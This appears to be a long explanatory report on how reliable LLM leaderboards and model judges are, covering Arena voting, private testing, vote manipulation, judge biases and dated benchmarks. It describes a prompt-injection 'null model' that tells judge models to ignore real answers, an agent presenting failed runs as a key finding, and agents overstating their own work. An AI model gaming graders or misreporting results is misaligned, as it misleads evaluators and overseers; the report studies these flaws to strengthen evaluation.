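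Sometimes no single scale can describe a group's preferences. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, although voters actually split 67 to 33 on every pair.

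The mix of prompts also affects which model wins, even when the models and voters stay the same. For example, a model might win 70% of votes against a rival on programming prompts and 45% on all others. If programming makes up 30% of the prompts, the model wins 52.5% of votes overall and beats its rival. At 10%, it wins 47.5% and loses.

Jung and colleagues found that programming and AI topics made up about 30% of Arena's prompts. Category rankings differed most from the overall ranking in data processing and analysis, where the correlation was 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics. The overall ranking would therefore have been a poor guide for a company choosing a model to clean its sales records.

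The voters aren't a random sample of users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. On disputed political questions, a model may gain votes by sharing the views of whichever group votes most. In 81 battles where only one answer took a side, that answer won 54% of the time, too close to half to show a preference for or against taking sides.

Arena publishes separate rankings for many categories, including eight occupational fields and a set of expert-level prompts that makes up 5.5% of the total. These rankings help readers whose work resembles a category, but each is based on fewer votes and still averages its voters' different tastes. Arena's own decisions can also change the overall mix of prompts. It reports that the battles it added in May 2026 contain longer and harder prompts, with more programming.

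### What votes measure well

A preference vote is close to a direct measurement of which assistant people enjoy using. Someone who asks for a birthday poem has no correct answer in mind. Even on factual questions, a clear explanation is more useful than a correct but unreadable one, so some of what style control removes is worth having. Arena's voters chose the correct mathematical answer about three times in four, so Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go too far in *Why machines will still not rule the world* when they conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users.

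Visitors also ask their own questions, so there is no published answer key to train on, although the prompts aren't all new. In the data that Jung and colleagues studied, the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" came up 205 times. A model can also learn the kinds of prompt visitors like to send.

Comparisons between answers are also less affected than individual grades when people's standards rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters were becoming harder to satisfy, probably because they had got used to better models. A leaderboard based on approval would have shown these unchanged models getting worse. But in 2024, the stronger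 model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level.

The main evidence that voters choose well comes from Arena's founders. Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. They asked graduate students at Berkeley, whom they call experts, to check facts online and judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle.

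| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Voters agree with expert 1 | Voters agree with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues regard this as high agreement and attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But when one model is much better, people often agree even if they judge carelessly. Voters chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. If their choices had been independent, they would still have agreed on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75% of battles. They actually agreed on 72.8%. The second expert's agreement with voters on GPT-3.5 Turbo is more impressive, at 83% compared with the 71% expected by chance. These calculations assume that the win rates and agreement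 rates cover the same votes.

Wu and Aji's crowd and experts also agreed little more than by chance (kappa = 0.08). Voters and experts can therefore disagree about many individual answers and still rank the same model first. The Berkeley experiment supports using votes to separate models as far apart as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B. It didn't include two leading models 10 points apart, where voters' slight shared preference for longer answers could decide the order.

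## How far can a preference ranking move without a better model?

A company can gain 10 points or more on a preference leaderboard without improving its model. It only has to test several versions in private and publish the best score. Every rating depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited, so the highest of several ratings usually belongs to a version that was lucky.

Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the published rating will be about 15 points too high on average, because the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. It would be about 6 points too high with two versions and about 22 with 50.

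A standard error of 10 rating points is realistic for a new model. When two models are equally strong, the standard error after n votes is 2/√n on the Bradley–Terry scale, or about 347/√n rating points. It falls to 10 points after about 1,200 votes, slightly more than the 1,000 that Arena requires.

### Luck or a better version?

Real versions of a model also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and luck adds a standard error of σ, the best of ten scores will be about 1.54 × √(τ² + σ²) above the average version's true rating. On average, τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that gain is real and the rest is luck.

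For example, if τ is 20 points and σ is 6.3 (the standard error after 3,000 votes), the best score will be about 32 points above the average. About 29 of those points reflect voters' real preference for the chosen version, and the other 3 are luck that new votes would remove.

Testing several versions can make a comparison unfair even when the chosen version's gain in ranking is real. A company that tries ten versions on Arena can pick the one its voters like best, while a rival that submits only one has to guess what they will like. The first company may rank higher even if its typical version is worse.

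### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, started a public dispute about this practice in April 2025. Between January and March, the researchers collected 5,864 battles on Arena and asked each anonymous model who had made it. The answers indicated 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates because a model can misidentify its maker.

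The paper also simulates the advantage, and its main text reports that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. A gain that large requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is wide for versions of one model. A version one standard deviation above the average would win 59% of votes against the average one. An appendix gives the result of the same simulation as a gain of 50 points from 20 versions, and uses a standard deviation of 20 points in a worked example. With that standard deviation and 3,000 votes per version, the expected gain from 20 versions is about 39 points.

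LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* calls the spread "arbitrarily chosen" and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of 50 identical submissions that also found a small effect. Identical submissions can differ only by luck, for which the formula above gives about 14 points. The two sides therefore nearly agree about luck but disagree about how much real versions differ, which only Arena and the companies have the data to check.

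The researchers also ran a live test with Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies was noise, because their error margins, about ±27 and ±20 points, overlapped. That is correct, but a company can still benefit from this noise by publishing only its higher score.

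LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear on this.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* then made a model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September 2025, the site introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that it had tested anonymously before release. New votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck. If a version gained 15 points by luck over 1,200 votes, about 6 of those points remain when the site pools those votes with 2,000 new ones. If the site counts only the new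 votes, the expected gain from luck is zero.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for further changes, including permanently publishing the score of every version tested. Arena's April 2026 policy is still to send an unreleased model's results privately to the developer and then remove the model.

### Learning what visitors ask

Testing on Arena also gives companies data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the model answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out models such as Llama, and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's revised version lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Open-weight and fully open-source models together account for 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's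 figure.

Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different proportions of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

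| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU did not improve. This suggests that a test without an answer key can still suffer from distributional contamination. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human votes, so a model might not gain as much on the real leaderboard. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on its Arena data.

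### How many hidden tests can a lead survive?

Readers rarely know how many versions a company tested, so they can't correct a score for the gain expected from luck. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden versions a company would have to test before luck could plausibly explain a published lead. They apply the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by average score on several static benchmarks.

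In the first edition of that ranking, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. A single version that was no better than its rival would have about a 0.45% chance of a lead that large. If the developer tried k such versions, the chance that at least one of them would get that lead would be at most k times as high, so it would stay below 5% for up to 11 versions.

The limit rises if the versions are similar, because versions that answer the same questions tend to score too high or too low together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. At the example correlations of 0.42 and 0.56, Yang and Chen calculate that the lead would survive 13 to 17 hidden versions. It would survive 27, the number attributed to Meta on Arena, only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after they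 allow for uncertainty in their other estimates. Outsiders can't measure this correlation because they have never seen the hidden versions.

Most of the ranking was uncertain even without hidden tests. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. On Arena, similarity between versions probably offers less protection, because different voters judge each version on different prompts.

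### Why votes about other models matter

A model can move in a ranking even if no vote about it changes. Suppose each pair of models A, B and C is compared 100 times. B beats A 55 times, A beats C 90 times, and B beats C 60 times.

| Models in the ranking | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45 | 55 | – | B |
| A, B and C | 135 | 115 | 50 | A |

Adding C puts A first, about 51 Bradley–Terry points ahead of B, although B wins most of their direct battles. If B had beaten C 85 times instead of 60, B would have 140 wins and come first, even with no change in the votes on A.

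When every pair of competitors meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins, as a Borda count does. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) credit the general result to Siththaranjan and colleagues and use it to predict that preference leaderboards share the Borda count's known weaknesses.

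If a single scale of strength described all the votes perfectly, adding model C would not change the expected order of models A and B. Real models have different strengths, so A may do unusually well against C. In about 100,000 published Arena votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models could move another model by one to four places among the rest. Some of this was chance, since removing random battles also moved models. But for 38% of models, including or excluding a single rival raised them more than removing random battles did.

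Arena's retirement of old models can also change the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025. In the paper's simulation of four models with a changing mix of prompts, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

### Deliberate manipulation

Fleisig and colleagues also tested how far a dishonest developer or voter could push a chosen model up a ranking of 55 models. They limited themselves to 10,000 extra votes, about 10% of the data, and ten extra copies of another model.

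| Change to the data | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Votes chosen to help one model | 15 to 20 places |
| Copies of another model added | 15 places |
| Extra prompts of a kind that suits the model | 15 places |
| Added copies and extra prompts together | 45 places |

Most models moved much less. Added copies usually raised a model by one to seven places, and the combined strategy raised only nine models by more than ten places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were easiest to move. Rises of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

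A model can rise in a preference ranking without dishonest votes. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when researchers added copies of real battles in Hungarian. The mix of languages can also change without anyone trying to help a model. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move models on the live site. Their main results for chosen votes assume that the voter knows which models wrote the anonymous answers. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 10% would be more than 500,000. Its programming and search leaderboards have about as many votes as the experiment's dataset, so they are more exposed.

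Each strategy needs a different defence. Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying voters and looking for people whose votes consistently help one model. Arena could limit submissions of similar models. It could also group prompts by type and give each group a fixed weight.

They also tested a version of Bradley–Terry that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest rise caused by added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The idea comes from elections, where research cited by Fleisig and colleagues found strategic voting and nomination effective under Kiribati's ordinary Borda count but much less so under Nauru's weighted version.

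### A first place that depended on two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings.

| Ranking | Results removed | Total results | Share removed |
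|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, web development | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two text votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 and came first.

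Two votes can change the order only when the ratings are almost equal, and the two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied. If a model has 5,000 battles, removing two surprising losses raises its rating by roughly a third of a point, while the standard error is about 5 points. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be this sensitive without any subjective votes.

MT-Bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is due to its expert judges and carefully written questions. But it compared only six models, so larger gaps between them may also explain the difference.

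In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three votes could also change the leader on Arena's text data, but random changes barely affected the overall order. When they required the overtaking model to lead by more than the confidence intervals, they needed 13 times as many changes on average, though several rankings still failed the test.

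A few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could also significantly change Arena's top rankings, according to a finding by Min and colleagues that Huang and colleagues cite.

### What is known to have happened?

None of these studies shows that anyone has rigged Arena's live ranking. The experiments on dropping, reversing and adding votes used published data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not investigate dishonest voting, and its researchers lacked the complete raw data needed to do so.

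Private testing was common. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a customised model.

It is not known how much Meta gained from choosing among its private versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts those versions, but without access to their final scores it cannot establish whether Meta chose its entry by its Arena score, or how much of the winning score was luck.

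## Do model judges remove the subjectivity?

A newly released model typically takes weeks or months to collect enough human votes on Arena, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers quickly and cheaply. Model judges also have preferences, although they look more objective than a crowd because they apply the same instructions to every answer. A benchmark with a single judge depends entirely on that judge's preferences.

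### Three ways to use a judge

The evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the answer to grade and instructions, and the harness extracts a verdict from the judge's reply.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this for 805 instructions, comparing each model with a version of GPT-4, and the score is the model's win rate. In direct assessment, the judge scores a single answer. MT-Bench uses a scale from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues have GPT-4 question a model for up to five rounds and rate its replies from 1 to 4 on qualities such as accuracy and conciseness.

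In the third form, the judge checks the answer against a reference answer or a list of criteria called a rubric. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion that applies. For a wedding speech, a judge could say which of two speeches is better, rate a single speech out of ten, or check whether it names both partners. The last method depends least on the judge's taste, but a speech can meet every criterion and still be dull.

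### What agreement with people establishes

Evaluators usually justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues compare several judges with human choices on about 650 AlpacaEval examples, each rated by four people.

| Judge | Agreement with the human majority | Correlation with the human ranking of models | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 0.97 | 68% |
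| One person | 65.7% | 1.00 | 64% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 68.8% | 0.90 | 78% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 | 59% |

GPT-4 predicted the majority's choice slightly better than a single person did. This result makes GPT-4 a good substitute for a human voter, but doesn't show that the majority chose the better answer. If people and GPT-4 both overlook an error, their matching choices still count as agreement.

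Some agreement can come from shared biases alone. If GPT-4 chose the longer answer 68% of the time and a person did so 64% of the time, and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on about 55% of pairs (0.68 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.36), compared with 50% if both chose at random.

The correlation of 0.97 looks much more impressive than the 69.2% because many mistakes cancel out when a benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts, though mistakes that consistently favour one model remain. GPT-4's verdicts also varied less than people's, but consistency doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

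### Order and length

Several studies cited in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that a judge may change its verdict when the order of two answers is reversed. Judges differ in which position they favour. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 often favoured the first answer and Llama 3 70B the last, while the smaller Llama 3 8B showed little preference.

Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge chooses on quality in 80% of comparisons but picks the first answer in the other 20%. A model that always appears first then wins 40 + 20 = 60% of comparisons. The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and to record a tie if the two runs pick different winners. Each model then wins 40% and ties 20%. This removes the unfair advantage but requires twice as many judgments, and it doesn't show which answer is better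 in the tied cases.

To counter length bias, AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length. Like Arena's style control, the adjustment may take away credit for useful detail. It can also favor a very short answer too much, as a 2024 experiment showed.

### One answer to every question

Zheng and colleagues tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the question. The first ones they tried returned self-promotion, such as the words "Pick me!" or a claim to meet every grading criterion. With GPT-4 as the judge, these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

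A different constant text had a win rate of 76.8%. It imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, told the judge to ignore the answers above, and added a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. If the judge evaluates these instead of the real answers, it has nothing to compare, so its bias towards the first answer decides the result. The researchers had labelled the first empty answer as their own model's. They also designed the text to win when the order was swapped, so the usual remedy for order bias did not stop it.

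They then added a string of near-gibberish, which they found by making random changes and keeping those that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. Because they assumed the benchmark's questions were secret, they tuned the string on other questions.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
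| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

Without length control, the constant answer's win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9%. The correction added almost 10 points because the text was short.

The null model has no information about any answer, so it wins by gaming the grader, and keeping the questions secret doesn't help. Two other defences also failed. The first was to hide the judge's real prompt and publish only paraphrases of it. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a text tuned on the paraphrases still had a 92.1% win rate under the hidden prompt. The second was to filter out improbable text, but the version without the gibberish passed the filter.

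Anyone who read a few of the 805 identical answers would have noticed the trick, but it would be harder to spot at the end of a normal answer. Zheng and colleagues found that adding it to GPT-3.5's answers also pushed the win rate above 90% with Llama 3 judges.

The main change since then has been a move to rubrics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes them as progressively replacing the other two forms. Evaluators adopted rubrics mainly because they give more detailed and interpretable grades. A rubric prompt has no second answer, so this trick would not work unchanged. But the judge still reads text written by the model it is grading, and someone could design a new text to exploit that.

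### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A model judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by using criteria that a program can check. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests. They asked 12 models to judge whether answers met these criteria, then compared the verdicts with the program's results.

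They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly marked those criteria as met. Their main measure is this error rate for the judge's own answers divided by its error rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was significantly above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges. GPT-5 had the highest, at 20.15. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, and the ratio can be very large when the errors in the denominator are rare. GPT-5's failures might also be harder to spot because it writes better programs. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty for the judges, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest group.

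The remaining bias may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when writing a program, it may misunderstand it in the same way when judging the program. Grouping answers by their average difficulty for 12 judges doesn't rule this out. Either cause would make the score too high, but hiding the author's name would help only with favouritism.

The results on IFEval were weaker. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly significant, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

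HealthBench has no program to check whether a response meets its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. Relative to that vote, and after correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points and scored GPT-5 12.5 points lower, which shifted the gap between the two models by 23 points. Llama 4 Maverick showed no preference for itself. These figures measure departures from the panel's vote, which may itself be wrong. The bias was larger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

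Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics or direct assessment, possibly because it puts the judge's own answer next to another model's. The researchers left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of this test to save money, so the result may not apply to them.

Stronger models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. On IFEval, more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference either. Guo and colleagues saw higher scores within model families when models graded one another, but Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly. Garg also found that models trained to have different characters gave different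 scores to identical stories. The choice of judge can therefore affect a score even when no judge is grading its own work.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour models trained on its answers. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and the strongest models are also the most popular judges. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the same model writes the training answers and judges the model trained on them.

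In one experiment, researchers gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's answers. They then compared these student models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using the three original models as judges. They repeated this with Qwen 2.5 14B in place of Mistral 7B.

The preference leakage score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. It expresses each difference as a percentage of that average, then takes the mean of the two results. For example, if each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

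| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two biases are equal, a score of 23.6% means each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair, because the measure depends on disagreement between the judges and would miss a bias they share.

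The effect weakens as the relationship between judge and teacher becomes more distant. When the teacher had learned from the judge, the score was still 19% to 22%. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when it was an older related model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing in answers from other sources reduced the score roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

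The judges seem to respond to style. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart picked the right one 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried recognisable traces of their teachers.

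Li and colleagues aptly call this contamination. In an ordinary leak, information about the answer key reaches the model during training. Here the judge's preferences serve as the answer key, and the student learns them from the training data. This can happen without any test question leaking, so a held-out test does not prevent it. It is closest to the distributional route, one of Angulo and colleagues' five, in which a model learns a pattern that the test rewards.

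This leak, unlike an ordinary one, depends on which model does the grading. The same answers can get an inflated score from GPT-4o and a fair one from an unrelated judge. A student model may also learn useful skills from its teacher, and that part of the gain should remain under a different judge.

Outsiders can't easily check for preference leakage because developers rarely disclose which models' answers they trained on. There is also little evidence of its effect on real leaderboards. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they class as students of GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on Arena. That is a small difference, and it comes from only three old models.

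### Convincing work that is wrong

Model judges are least reliable when the work looks good and the mistake is hard to find. The Remote Labor Index uses human graders to measure how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as 3D models and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt by the index's developers to replace these graders with an AI agent that opened the files and inspected the work.

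They adjusted the judge's threshold until it matched the human success rate of about 3% for four earlier models, and then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Success rate, human graders | Success rate, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings. An evaluator who checked only the ranking would have approved a judge that overstated success by a factor of two or three.

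In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at its shape. Current agents are weak at operating such software, so a model judge tends to share the limitations of the models it grades. A threshold set on poorer work may also be too lenient for work that looks more polished.

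Text can hide mistakes in a similar way. In one research task that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that read only the conclusion could easily accept it.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by having a separate agent criticise it. Such criticism can improve the work even if the critic is too unreliable to give the final score.

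### Panels, calibration and programs

A panel limits the influence of any one judge. Suppose five judges vote on whether an answer meets a criterion that it actually fails, and one always votes yes. If each of the others has an independent 20% chance of wrongly voting yes, the biased judge decides the outcome only when the other four split two against two, which happens 15% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members on IFEval and less biased, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. A panel can't correct a preference that all its members share, such as one for longer answers.

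Evaluators can also measure a judge's bias and correct for it. Li and colleagues found that, in comparisons people had already judged, GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its output 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but using a separate set of examples to estimate and adjust for the bias cut the difference to 7.3 points. The Remote Labor Index shows the risk that a correction that fits old models may not fit new ones.

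A reference answer also helps, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. It only has to recognise, for example, that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer. Without a reference answer, the judge needs subject knowledge, so Yu and colleagues use only questions that their judge can answer correctly. This excludes the hardest questions, which are the most useful for comparing models stronger than the judge. A reference answer can also be wrong, in which case the judge may reject correct work.

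A model judge is unnecessary when a program can check the answer, as it can for mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, formal proofs and many programming tasks. Even the best judges in Pombal and colleagues' experiment got about 9% of the IFEval criteria wrong, although a few lines of code can check criteria such as the number of commas without error. Running a program against tests removes the judge's preferences, but the tests can be faulty, as some were in SWE-bench Verified.

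A program can check only part of many tasks. It can confirm that a wedding speech is under 600 words, but not whether the speech is moving. For that judgment, an evaluator can use human raters or a panel of models unrelated to those being tested, and report their ratings separately from the program's results.

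## Do fresh or generated tests avoid the three defects?

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended, and several research groups have built tests on this principle. But someone still has to decide who may see the new questions and who grades the answers, so a test that avoids contamination can still involve black-box operation or subjective preference.

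### Questions with a date

LiveBench (2024) began with 18 tasks in six categories, including mathematics, programming and data analysis. Its developers planned to add questions every month, some based on recent research papers, news articles and film synopses. A program checks each reply against a known correct answer, so neither voters nor model judges affect the score.

UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench*, a guide for people who run the test, describes a slower schedule. All the questions change every six months, and the developers delay publishing the newest ones. Outsiders can't check these questions for faults until they are published, when they can also enter training data. In June 2024, for example, the developers withdrew a reasoning task because ambiguities in how their program read the answers had produced misleading results. They also changed "Contamination-Free" in their title to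 "Contamination-Limited", the wording of the published *LiveBench* paper.

Replacing every question also breaks the comparison with earlier scores, unless the evaluator can run the older models on the new questions.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects problems from three programming contest sites and records when each one appeared. It keeps old problems but tests each model only on those published after that model's training data ended. The model's program must pass all of a problem's hidden tests to count as correct.

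The dates also suggest that some models had been exposed to older problems. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, DeepSeek's programming models did abruptly worse on problems that the site LeetCode published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on those published after its own cutoff in late 2023. The same models' scores changed much more smoothly on problems from another site, AtCoder. An increase in the difficulty of LeetCode's problems is a less likely explanation, because a single change would not explain why different models' scores fell at different dates.

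This method works only while somebody keeps adding new problems. LiveCodeBench grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth, but the newest date from April 2025, and by July 2026 the maintainers had published no later release. For a model trained on text from 2026, LiveCodeBench is therefore a static benchmark whose problems may all be in the training data.

The date filter could leave few problems even while the collection was growing. The sixth release added 175 problems, and about that many would remain for a model whose training data ended in January 2025. A score of 80% on 175 problems has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

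Scores are now also too high to separate the best models. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that runs its own version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 90.52%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 89.78%. With about 1,000 problems, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, which is larger than the gap between them. Vals AI considers the test saturated and has stopped running new models on it. Much of the rise since GPT-4o, which scores 43.44% on the same leaderboard, must be real, given what current models can do elsewhere, but none of the problems is new enough to show how much.

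### A bank of 220,000 questions

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) change the test for every run without writing new questions each time. They collected exam questions from Chinese universities and kept 78,009 after two reviewers examined each one. A language model then turned these into more than 220,000 questions, for example by converting a four-option multiple-choice question into four fill-in-the-blank questions. Each run draws 1,000 questions from ten disciplines and sends them to the model being tested without the answers. GPT-4o grades each reply from 0 to 3, and the harness converts the total to a score out of 100.

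Testing a closed model reveals only a small part of the question bank to its developer. If a developer saved all 3,000 questions from three runs, about 14 questions in a later random draw of 1,000 would be exact repeats, and about 38 would come from an exam question the developer had already seen in some form. GPT-4o scored 82.5, so knowing all 38 answers would raise its score by at most 0.7 points.

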